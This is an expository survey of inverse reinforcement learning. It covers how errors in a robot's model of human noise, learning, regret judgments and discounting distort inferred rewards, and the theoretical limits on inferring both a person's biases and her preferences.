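Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. The researchers then had a computer work out where each player expected her next action to take the craft, and take the action that would really get it there. Players landed significantly more often with this help. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions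 rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The study tested assistance, not the inference of rewards, since the players' goal was already known. It also doesn't establish that the players held false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much thought. Slow reactions could produce the same pattern. The explanation hardly matters for helping someone land, but it would matter if a robot had to predict whether telling a player about the gravity would change what she does.

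### Noise in seeing and moving

Someone who wakes in the night may walk to the lamp before the door, even though the lamp is out of her way, because she can't see where she is going. A robot with good night vision might miss this explanation and conclude that she values reaching the lamp for its own sake.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, simulated almost this situation. ("Inverse optimal control" is the usual name for IRL in research on movement.) Their agent had to reach a target in a room with a light at horizontal position 5. Its estimate of its own position was off by a typical error of σ|x − 5|, so it saw better near the light. The cost of a path included a term

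c(x − 5)²

for every step, which makes an agent with a positive c want to be near the light for its own sake. The simulated agent had c = 0 and σ = 0.2. It went to the light, worked out where it was, and then went to the target.

A maximum causal entropy method, which assumes that the agent always knows its position, inferred that the agent liked the lit part of the room. Because an observer can't see the agent's beliefs, Straub and colleagues keep a probability distribution over what the agent might believe about its position at each moment. They then look for the costs and noise level that make the observed path most likely. This gave a c close to zero and a σ close to the true value.

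In four other simulated tasks, the new method's estimates had a median relative error of between 11% and 41%, against 93% to 382% for the maximum causal entropy method. These figures overstate the new method's advantage in estimating rewards, because they combine errors in the costs with errors in the noise levels, which the simpler method is poorly equipped to estimate. The comparison also favours the new method because the simulated agents behaved exactly as it assumes.

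Noise in a person's own movements distorts the inferred costs in another way. The harder people push, the less precise they are. Suppose someone wants to slide a cup a distance d along a table. If she pushes with strength u, the cup travels u on average, with a typical error of κu. The expected squared miss is (u − d)² + κ²u². If effort costs her a further ru², her best push is

u = d / (1 + κ² + r)

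With κ = 0.2 and r = 0.01, she aims about 5% short, partly because she dislikes effort but mostly because a gentler push is more accurate. A method that ignores the noise attributes the whole shortfall to her dislike of effort, so it infers r = 0.05, five times the true value. Her average push depends only on κ² + r, so it isn't enough to separate the two causes, but we can separate them by estimating κ from the scatter of repeated pushes.

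This example is invented, but Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, measured the effect in a realistic model of a reaching arm. The model has costs for effort, for still moving at the end, and for still accelerating at the end. When their method allowed for noise that grows with the strength of the movement, the typical error in the inferred costs was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When it left out that noise, the error was 1.766. If the logarithms are natural, the inferred costs were typically wrong by 3% in the first case and by a factor of nearly six in the second.

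A compromise that assumed noise of a constant size, set to the true average, still gave an error of 0.702, or a factor of about two. In the cup example, a constant error wouldn't help at all with the average push, because it adds the same expected miss to a gentle push and a hard one, so it gives her no reason to be gentle.

These results also come from simulated movements. Schultheis and colleagues applied the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets, and the inferred costs reproduced its movements convincingly. As with the taxi drivers, though, nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

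### People who are still learning

Alice would soon notice that her heater switch turns on the fan. A robot that fits one fixed set of preferences and beliefs to everything she does would average over her behaviour before and after the discovery, even though her beliefs had changed.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a person learning to navigate a slippery 5 by 5 grid with a hole and two rewards. The rewards could take 25 combinations of values, so a robot with no evidence gave the true combination a probability of 4%. When the robot assumed that the person already knew the grid, this probability was barely above 4% even after 181 attempts. The early attempts misled the robot most, and its inferences from single attempts improved as the person learned the grid. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice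 of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

The robot did much better when it modelled the person as learning, even if it was wrong about how she learned. The learners differed in λ, a number between 0 and 1. The higher λ is, the more a learner judges an action by everything that followed it, rather than by the immediate reward plus her current estimate of what comes next. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the robot gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% whenever it assumed a λ between 0 and 0.8.

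A learner can even reveal more about her preferences than an expert. Giles and Chan give the example of two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. If the results become completely random, an expert knows that the actions make no difference, so her choices reveal nothing. A learner who tries one action, gets a banana and then tries the other suggests by switching that she wanted an apple, even though she has drawn the wrong lesson about the actions. In the slippery grid, learners were more informative than experts when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less informative at β = 10.

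How much a robot can in principle learn about a person's rewards by watching her learn depends on how she explores. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses a simple case to show why the robot learns so little if it assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero. Suppose she takes the same action every time. She loses nothing if that action is the only good one, or if all the actions are equally good. Any guess the robot makes will be far from one of these two rewards, however long it watches. It can still do nearly as well as she does by copying her last action.

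If her choices instead converge to the noisy rule, the robot can estimate the differences between the rewards by counting how often she takes each action and dividing the logarithms of the shares by β. But her early mistakes stay in the count. Suppose she likes one café 2 more than another, but picks at random for the first 50 visits because she doesn't know them yet, and then follows the noisy rule with β = 1. After 100 visits she has gone to the better café about 69% of the time, and the estimated difference is 0.8. After 1,000 visits it is 1.83. The paper's bound on the error shrinks in a similar way, but it is loose if there is an action she rarely takes, because the robot then has few examples of it to count. The paper proves the bound but reports no test of it on people.

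### Corrections for a reason the robot does not know

In all the cases so far, the robot's features included whatever the person cared about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, study what happens when they don't. A robot arm is carrying a cup past someone who thinks the arm is too close, so she pushes it away. The push also lowers the cup a little. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, so it infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it close to the table from then on.

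The update that leads to this conclusion is simple. Let Φ(path) be the feature totals along a path. After a push, the robot changes its reward weights to

θ′ = θ + α[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

where α sets the size of the step. (Bobu and colleagues write the weights as costs, which reverses the sign.) Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues had used this update in 2017, and it has the same form as the gradient in maximum entropy IRL. Every known feature that the push happened to change shares the credit for it. In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed changing only one weight per push, because people often disturb several features by accident. That helps when the right feature is on the list. When it isn't, the robot still has to pick a wrong one.

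Keeping track of its uncertainty doesn't help the robot either. A Bayesian robot divides its belief among the sets of weights it can represent, and none of them captures the reason for the push. Evidence can shift belief from one set to another, but it can't lower the robot's belief in all of them at once.

Bobu and colleagues look for a sign that none of them fits. If the person had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore works out the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

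β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and β̂ estimates how rational the person would be if she cared only about the known features. Suppose she pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 1 down. A force of 1 straight down would have lowered the cup as much, so with k = 3 the estimate is 3/(2 × (17 − 1)), or about 0.09. If she had pushed 1 down and only 0.5 sideways, the estimate would have been 6.

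The robot converts β̂ into the probability that the push was about something its weights cover, using sample pushes whose purpose the researchers had set. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes those weights, and at zero it doesn't change them at all.

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to push a real robot arm to correct one thing, either its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting. When it had no such feature, the pushes still noticeably changed the features it did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that people did not intend to teach it.

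In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot arm while it was learning. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious update brought its path significantly closer to the desired one than the simple update did. When it had the feature, the researchers found no significant difference, although a study this small could miss a slight one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious update. But they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for doing the task as they wanted, which is understandable because it had only learned when to ignore their corrections.

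*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the longer study that followed, notes the same limitation. In one of its examples, the robot's model includes only distance from the table, and a person keeps turning the mug upright. It reports that the ordinary method learned fictitious weights and the arm's path oscillated. The cautious method greatly reduced this unintended learning, but the robot did not learn that she wanted the mug upright, so she would have to correct it again on the next trip.

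The test for relevance can also fail in both directions. Someone weak or clumsy may push inefficiently when correcting for a feature already on the robot's list, and the robot will discount her correction. Someone sitting above the arm may push it straight down to get it away from her, and the robot will interpret this as a preference about the table. As with correlated features, the push fits the wrong explanation just as well as the right one. Bobu and colleagues would prefer a robot that identifies the missing feature and adds it to its list, but they point out that a single correction provides very little data for learning a feature.

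### Judging a path by its reward or by its mistakes

Robots can also learn rewards by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual human model assumes that the viewer adds up the reward within each clip, and that the log odds of her preferring one clip equal the difference between the sums. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best that was possible. For a path whose results involve no chance, and without discounting, the shortfall is

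regret = V(start) − [reward within the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward obtainable from a state onwards.

Two clips show a person in the hall, starting three minutes from her front door. The direct route crosses the carpet, and every other route is at least six minutes longer. In the first clip she walks straight to the door, and in the second she walks in the opposite direction for three minutes. With the owner's weights of −0.5 per minute and −2 per carpet crossing, the sums and regrets are as follows.

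| Clip | Reward within the clip | Best reward still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the carpet and reaches the door | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks away from the door | −1.5 | −5 | 3 |

If the owner judges by summed reward, she prefers the second clip 88% of the time, because it has no carpet in it. If she judges by regret, she prefers the first 95% of the time, because the second person is going the wrong way. If she judges by regret but the robot assumes summed reward, the robot misreads her preference. Both clips last three minutes, so the robot can attribute her preference only to the carpet crossing. A 95% preference for the first clip corresponds to log odds of 3, so the robot infers a weight of +3 per crossing.

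Clips of equal length cause a further problem for the summed-reward model. Adding the same amount to the reward for every minute raises both sums equally, so the viewer's answers can't show whether walking is good or bad. A robot that wrongly learns that walking is good may never go home. Under the regret model, wasted minutes count against a clip, so her answers do show which it is. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited preferences generated by regret, the regret model recovers a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They also show that the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee, even when people do judge by summed reward.

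They also tested which model fits people better. Participants learned the rewards of a simulated delivery task on a grid and then chose between pairs of short paths. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards inferred with it led to better behaviour. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could check the inferences against the true values. But the participants had just learned the task, and a viewer can judge regret only if she has some idea of the best path. Someone who has never seen the building may not know that the second person is walking away from the door.

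The wrong model does less harm if the robot can learn a reward of any form. When someone judges by regret, a summed-reward model can fit her answers perfectly by learning r + V(s′) − V(s) for each step, because these terms add up to minus the regret. This learned reward is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. But a robot with only one weight for minutes and one for crossings can't represent V, so it wrongly attributes V's effect on her answers to the carpet. Even a flexible reward learned this way depends on the layout of one hall, so if somebody moves the front door, the robot will still get reward for walking towards its old position.

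## How much error in the reward a small error in the human model can cause

In the last two sections, the human models were often badly wrong. They left out a locked door, a bias or a false belief, so the robot inferred the wrong reward. Researchers can correct such mistakes once they know about them, but no model of human behaviour will ever be exact. It therefore matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

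Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that under reasonable conditions the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate, in several papers from 2023 and 2024, conclude that a very mild mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. Both sets of theorems can be true because they rest on different assumptions about which rewards are possible and which errors count.

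### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a person takes action a with probability P(a) and the model predicts probability M(a), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / M(a))

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions are exact. If the owner of the hall goes round the carpet on 73% of days, but the model predicts 60% when given her true weights, the divergence is 0.037. If the model predicted that she would never cross the carpet, the divergence would be infinite, as it is for any model that rules out something people sometimes do.

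The divergence varies between states, so Hong and colleagues summarise it in two ways. The worst-case divergence is the largest value across all states and all possible weights. The average divergence uses only the person's true weights and averages over states in proportion to the time she spends in each.

They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. They chose this over regret because a robot may use the reward in environments nobody foresaw, and in some environments a small difference between the inferred and true rewards causes a large loss. They also assume that, under the correct human model, only one set of weights fits the data best.

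### A tiny bias that leads to the opposite conclusion

The first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed human model, any data and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the weights is more than half of the largest possible squared distance.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of any number between 0 and 1, like setting a dial. One unknown weight, θ, also lies between 0 and 1. Low settings are better when θ is near 0, and high settings are better when it is near 1. The robot sees the person set the dial to exactly 1, assumes that she is noisily rational, and infers that θ is about 1.

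The real person is also noisily rational, except that if her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more attracted to a tiny interval around the setting 1 than the noisy rule implies. Someone who knew this would infer from the same observation that her θ is close to 0, so the robot's error is almost as large as it could be.

The model error is still tiny because the interval is so narrow. If the interval is a trillionth wide, a person with θ near 0 chooses a setting inside it less than once in 3,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.006, much less than the 0.037 in the hall.

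The theorem is not very alarming in practice, because the same calculation shows that the robot goes wrong only if it observes one of those rare choices. Hong and colleagues require each observed action to be the person's single most likely one, but with continuous actions even the most likely one can be very rare. They acknowledge that the bias is contrived, since it affects exactly the actions in the data and no others. The trick also doesn't work with a short list of options, where making one option much more likely is itself a large model error.

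### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem gives a limit on the error:

average of ‖inferred weights − true weights‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average on the left is over the data sets that the person might produce. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For each action in each state, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against the reward weights, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it can't have two separate peaks.

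With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the weights whose predictions diverge least from the person's real behaviour. At the true weights, this divergence equals the model error. Divergence can't be negative, so the best-fitting weights can reduce it by at most the model error. If the curve bends at a rate of at least c, weights at a distance d from the best fit have a divergence at least (c/2)d² higher. So when d is the distance between the best fit and the true weights, (c/2)d² can't exceed the model error, which gives the limit above. Hong and colleagues assume the condition on the curve for both the real person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, which a researcher can check.

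The cyclist from the section on averaging shows how large c might be. She chooses among routes with one, two and three busy roads, and her weight on each crossing is −1. Under the noisy rule with β = 1, the rate of bending is the variance of the number of crossings that the model predicts. If the robot considers weights between −2 and 2, the smallest variance is 0.159, so the squared error is at most 12.6 times the divergence. The robot could therefore get the sign of her weight wrong only if the divergence were at least 0.079. The actual threshold is higher than this bound, at 0.31, because her behaviour would have to look like a random choice among the routes.

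If the robot considers weights between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.007 and the multiplier rises to about 290. When preferences are that strong, behaviour barely changes with the weight, so a small modelling error can look like a large difference in preference.

With several weights, the condition is stricter. In the hall, many pairs of weights fit the days with a 2-minute detour equally well, so the curve for those days is flat in one direction and c is zero. The short argument only requires the curve to bend on average over all the days, and the days with a 6-minute detour provide the missing bend. But if every fast road had a toll, no collection of trips would separate the two weights, and the theorem would give no limit.

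### Where the condition fails

Hong and colleagues illustrate log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate even better should never make her switch to vanilla. Log-concavity fails if an action can become less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again.

A small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward even when the person plans well. In their counterexample, a person stands in the middle of a 3 by 3 grid, and going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is greater. Suppose her best alternative is worth 6. Going up is then best only if θ is below 4 or above 6. A robot that sees her go up has two very different explanations, and a small error in its model of her could switch it from one to the other.

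The second peak comes from planning rather than any odd psychology. An action's value depends on the best plan that starts with it, and which plan is best can change as the weights change. The noisy rule never produces a second peak in a single choice among options with fixed features, but it can in sequential problems, so researchers have to check for one there.

### How the limits look for two biases

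For two common biases, Hong and colleagues also limit the average divergence itself. If the person is wrong about what her actions do, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in her beliefs) / (1 − γ)²

where the error in her beliefs is the largest total difference between the probabilities she expects and the real ones. If she discounts the future by γ′ when the robot assumes γ, the last part becomes |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

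Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they can be far too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ = 0.98, as in the paper's gridworlds, an error of 0.01 in her beliefs gives a limit of 750. By comparison, someone who picks among the five actions at random, while the model gives one of them a 99% probability, has a divergence of only 3.2. The formulas therefore show that a small enough bias does little harm, but not whether a realistic bias is small enough.

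### Tests in gridworlds and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether the two errors rise together in practice. Their gridworlds were 8 by 4 squares, with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The robot inferred the goal's value from among 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming the simulated person was noisily rational.

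Some of these people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. Others discounted the future too heavily, so they settled for the nearer stopping place. In all three versions of the grid, the error in the goal's value was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence grew. The divergence also predicted the error better than the strength of the bias did. In one grid, the same false belief about slipping distorted the inferred reward more than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more.

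The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues had also used. The robot had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the landing pad was in, using 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the thrusters worked or had not finished learning the game. Again, the error in the inferred reward rose with the error in the human model.

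For the last test, 10 people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to neglect gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate all 10 players and treated it as the true human policy. They then changed the robot's human model in steps, from a near-perfect player towards this network. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the network. The trend was similar when they kept the model fixed and changed the simulated person instead.

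These results support the theorem, but the tests were easy in several ways. The robot only had to infer one number, so it could not confuse two weights. The range of candidates also limited the error, since with a true value of 3 and candidates from 1 to 4, the squared error could not exceed 4. And a blend of two policies is an unusually safe kind of model error. If the human network makes up half of the blend, the model gives every human action at least half of its real probability, so the divergence can't exceed 0.69. A researcher who improves a model by adding a psychological theory has no such limit on the divergence, because the theory may fit most behaviour better and still rule out something people do.

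### Which mistakes leave the order of policies unchanged

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes in a human model are completely harmless. They assume the robot has unlimited data, so it knows the person's policy exactly and picks a reward that would produce this policy under its model. The model is robust to a mistake if every reward the robot could pick is equivalent to the true one. They also require that the person's policy be possible under the model.

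Two rewards are equivalent in the strict sense if they rank all policies in the same order, and in the lenient sense if they have the same best policies.

The model that assumes a person always acts optimally is not robust to any mistake, even in the lenient sense. A robot using it assumes that the actions she takes are exactly the best ones, so it gets the set of best actions wrong if she takes a worse action or never takes one that is equally good.

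The noisily rational model does much better in the lenient sense. It identifies the best policies correctly whenever the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best ones most often, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential rule. This fits the earlier finding that the model fails when someone chooses the worse option 75% of the time.

In the strict sense, the noisily rational model is robust only to a wrong β. Suppose the real person has reward R but doesn't follow the robot's model. The robot finds another reward, R′, under which a noisily rational person would behave exactly as she does. For R′ to rank all policies as R does, the two can differ only by the harmless changes from the first section. Of these, only scaling affects how a noisily rational person behaves, and it has the same effect as changing β. So her behaviour can differ from what the model predicts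 for R only in the way that a different β would produce.

The hall example shows how the two standards differ. Suppose the owner thinks harder about long detours, so that β is 1 when the detour takes 2 minutes and 2 when it takes 6. She then goes round on 73% of days with the short detour and 12% of days with the long one. A robot that assumes β is always 1 infers weights of −0.75 per minute and −2.5 per crossing. It still picks the best route on both kinds of day. But it infers that avoiding a crossing is worth 3.3 minutes instead of 4, so it would wrongly cross if the detour took 3.5 minutes. Even with the original detours, if both kinds of day are equally common, the owner is indifferent between always crossing and always going round, but the inferred reward favours always crossing.

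Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the maximum causal entropy model. With that model, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the robot's mistake is about how much the person values randomness.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2023 paper also proves that none of the three standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the robot has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions do. Skalse and Abate expected at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but a year later they found that this isn't true in general.

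To measure how wrong an inferred order of policies is, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance called STARC in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard human model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in a world where actions make no difference.

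Potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. In the kitchen example, the rewards of 9 for entering and −10 for leaving cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. For a robot with a discount factor of 0.95, they add up to 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5.

A potential of 1,000 would turn this into −50, and a potential of −1,000 into +50. People who all behave identically with a discount factor of 0.9 could therefore have very different rewards, some of which would make the robot avoid the kitchen and others go there constantly. The robot sees the same behaviour in every case, so it infers the same reward. If two of the people's rewards are nearly opposite, the inferred reward must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Bringing the discount factors closer together doesn't help, because a larger potential makes up for it.

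A mistake about what actions do has the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where trying to move right takes a person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If each person's rewards for moving left are the negatives of their rewards for moving right, the two people behave identically on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where every move goes straight, the first would go right and the second would go left.

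A third result covers any error in the robot's human model that changes the person's policy only slightly. If such errors are possible, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1. Suppose two routes are equally long and one crosses the carpet. Someone with a weight of −0.01 on crossings avoids the carpet 50.25% of the time, and someone with +0.01 avoids it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted behaviour is enough to mistake one person for the other.

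Skalse and Abate say that this example is not worrying by itself, since few people will have a reward so close to zero. But considering only rewards above a certain size doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without strengthening the preference it expresses. A reward can contain large numbers for entering and leaving kitchens and still express only a faint preference. However, the distance depends only on how rewards order policies, and ignores how much is at stake. Someone whose whole preference is worth 0.01 per trip loses very little when a robot gets it backwards.

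### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that a slightly wrong discount factor can cause in the inferred reward, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that this error can be very large. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best and that every change in the weights shows up in behaviour. Skalse and Abate's proof relies on pairs of rewards that differ greatly but lead to identical behaviour. If the robot's weights could express potential shaping, the likelihood would be flat in that direction, so c would be zero and Hong and colleagues' limit would be infinite.

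Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique best reward fails in most real problems, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues hardly examine. Hong and colleagues themselves call their uniqueness assumption "rather strong" and say they made it to study modelling errors separately from ambiguity. They also warn that someone who relies on their limit when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without noticing.

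Whether the objection matters depends on how many different rewards the robot can express. If it has only one weight for minutes and one for crossings, it can't attribute a large bonus to entering the kitchen. A wrong discount factor then has a limited effect that we can calculate. Suppose someone discounts at 0.9, the robot assumes 0.95, and the only unknown is how much she values a benefit that follows her action. The robot always gets the sign of that value right, but it underestimates the size by 5% if the benefit comes one step later and by 42% if it comes ten steps later. At fifty steps, the estimate is about a fifteenth of the true value.

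A short list of features may leave out something the person cares about, as it did for the woman who pushed the robot arm away. A longer list makes this less likely but gives the robot more ways to explain the same behaviour.

The two groups also ask for different kinds of assurance. In Skalse and Abate's framework, a single pair of possible rewards can be enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if nobody has ever had either of them. Their theorems rule out guarantees but don't show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate suggest relaxing the requirement by finding a set that contains the true reward with, say, 95% probability, and having the robot search only within that set. If the model is robust for all the rewards in the set, the guarantee holds with 95% probability. In their extreme example, the rewards depend on a single move, so a wrong discount factor does no harm to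 the best policy. However, it is difficult to know that the true reward is in the set.

The measures of error can give different results for the same mistake. If the cyclist's β is 1 and the robot assumes 0.1, it infers a weight of −10 instead of −1. The squared error used by Hong and colleagues would be 81, but Skalse and Abate's distance would be zero because the routes are still ranked in the same order. In the carpet example with weights of −0.01 and +0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the ranking is reversed. A limit on the distance between weights therefore rules out a sign error only if the limit is smaller than the size of the weight.

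Bayesian statistics has a similar split. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues (2015), who showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk (2020), who showed that inference is stable if the distance between models is measured differently.

### Which result applies in practice

| Situation | Most relevant result | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A few known features, and choices varied enough to separate them | Hong and colleagues, limit on the average error | A better human model should give better weights; the limit is weak if c is small |
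| The robot needs only the best policy, in the surroundings where it watched the person | Skalse and Abate, 2023 | Noisy rationality is good enough if she usually takes the best action and there is plenty of data |
| The reward can take almost any form, and the discount factor or the effects of actions are uncertain | Skalse and Abate, 2024 | No guarantee, even if the error is tiny |
| A few observations of continuous actions | Hong and colleagues, contrived bias | A very large error is possible but unlikely |

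Which row applies to a household robot could depend on where it uses the owner's weights, even if its software stays the same. If the robot learns the weights in the hall and uses them only there, the second row applies. If it uses them to plan a route through a hotel, it also needs the right ratio between them.

Later work has looked for assumptions that make the problem easier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues under which only one reward fits the behaviour. For every state, somebody must already know a way of acting whose expected reward is zero, which might be standing still. The shaped kitchen reward subtracts 1 for each step spent waiting there, so a robot that knows waiting has zero reward can reject the shaped reward. This removes the ambiguity behind the kitchen example, but uniqueness alone doesn't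 protect against a wrong human model, since Hong and colleagues also assume uniqueness in their discouraging theorem.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead restricts the kind of mistake, by assuming that a single reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment where the robot watches her. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper had shown that, for noisily rational and maximum entropy models, small errors in the inferred reward are guaranteed only when a nearby reward explains the behaviour in this way. The 2026 paper adds that if the robot is wrong about β, the loss in the demonstrator's performance, as measured in the robot's model, grows at most with the square of the relative error. The limit for a 10% error is therefore one twenty-fifth of the limit for a 50% error. The assumption is plausible for someone who is slightly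 mistaken about the goal, but less so for someone with false beliefs about what her actions do, because the reward that explains her mistakes in one building may not explain them in another.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view, summarising Skalse and Abate's work as showing that an incorrect human model almost always produces an incorrect reward. It proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from data. The summary is fair if a "correct" reward must rank all policies in the right order. If the robot needs only the best policy in familiar surroundings, the 2023 theorem allows much more error in the human model.

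## Learning a person's biases from their behaviour

If nobody knows in advance which biases a person has, a robot might try to learn both her biases and what she wants by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that her behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into her behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. A robot that doesn't know the planner has to find a planner and a reward that together explain what she does, and very different pairs explain it equally well.

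### Three explanations of the same choice

When going round the carpet takes 2 minutes longer than crossing it, the owner of the hall goes round on 73% of days. The explanation so far has been that she is noisily rational, with β = 1 and weights of −0.5 per minute and −2 per crossing. With these weights, going round is worth 1 more to her than crossing.

Now suppose she likes both extra walking (weight +0.5) and crossing the carpet (weight +2), but has β = −1, so she tends to pick whatever she values less. Going round is now worth 1 less than crossing. The noisy rule depends only on β times the value, so the two minus signs cancel in every situation, and here she still goes round on 73% of days.

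She could also have no preferences. Her planner would then be a fixed habit that produces the same behaviour whatever her reward is.

| Explanation | Weights (per minute, per crossing) | Goes round when the detour is 2 minutes | Goes round when it is 6 minutes | What a robot serving these weights does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | −0.5, −2 | 73% | 27% | Takes the best route |
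| Anti-rational, β = −1 | +0.5, +2 | 73% | 27% | Takes the worst route |
| Habit | 0, 0 | 73% | 27% | Takes any route |

This is the most extreme sign error, because every weight is reversed. Feature averaging got signs wrong because it left out the person's other options. Here, the opposite of her true reward still fits her behaviour perfectly, even though the robot knows all her options and exactly how often she takes each one.

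The same trick works for any reward. Nothing the owner does could disprove the claim that she wants to flood her house but has a planner that produces her actual behaviour regardless of that wish.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly this could turn out. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward it can't rule out for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, if there are two options, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller regret.

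### Why simplicity and more data don't help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn a program for the true pair into one for its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward twice, once in the reward itself and once where the planner reads it. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

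Treating the person's behaviour as a habit that ignores reward is close to the simplest explanation. Any program that contains a planner and a reward that together produce the behaviour can compute it by running the planner on the reward, so describing the behaviour takes hardly more code than describing the simplest such pair. A few more lines turn that description into a planner that ignores the reward.

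The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the habit, because a complete planner would have to include many detailed facts about human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include many such effects and their sizes. If the true pair is not much more complex, it may be as simple as the habit, but then its opposite would be too.

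People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Standard IRL makes such an assumption whenever it requires β to be positive.

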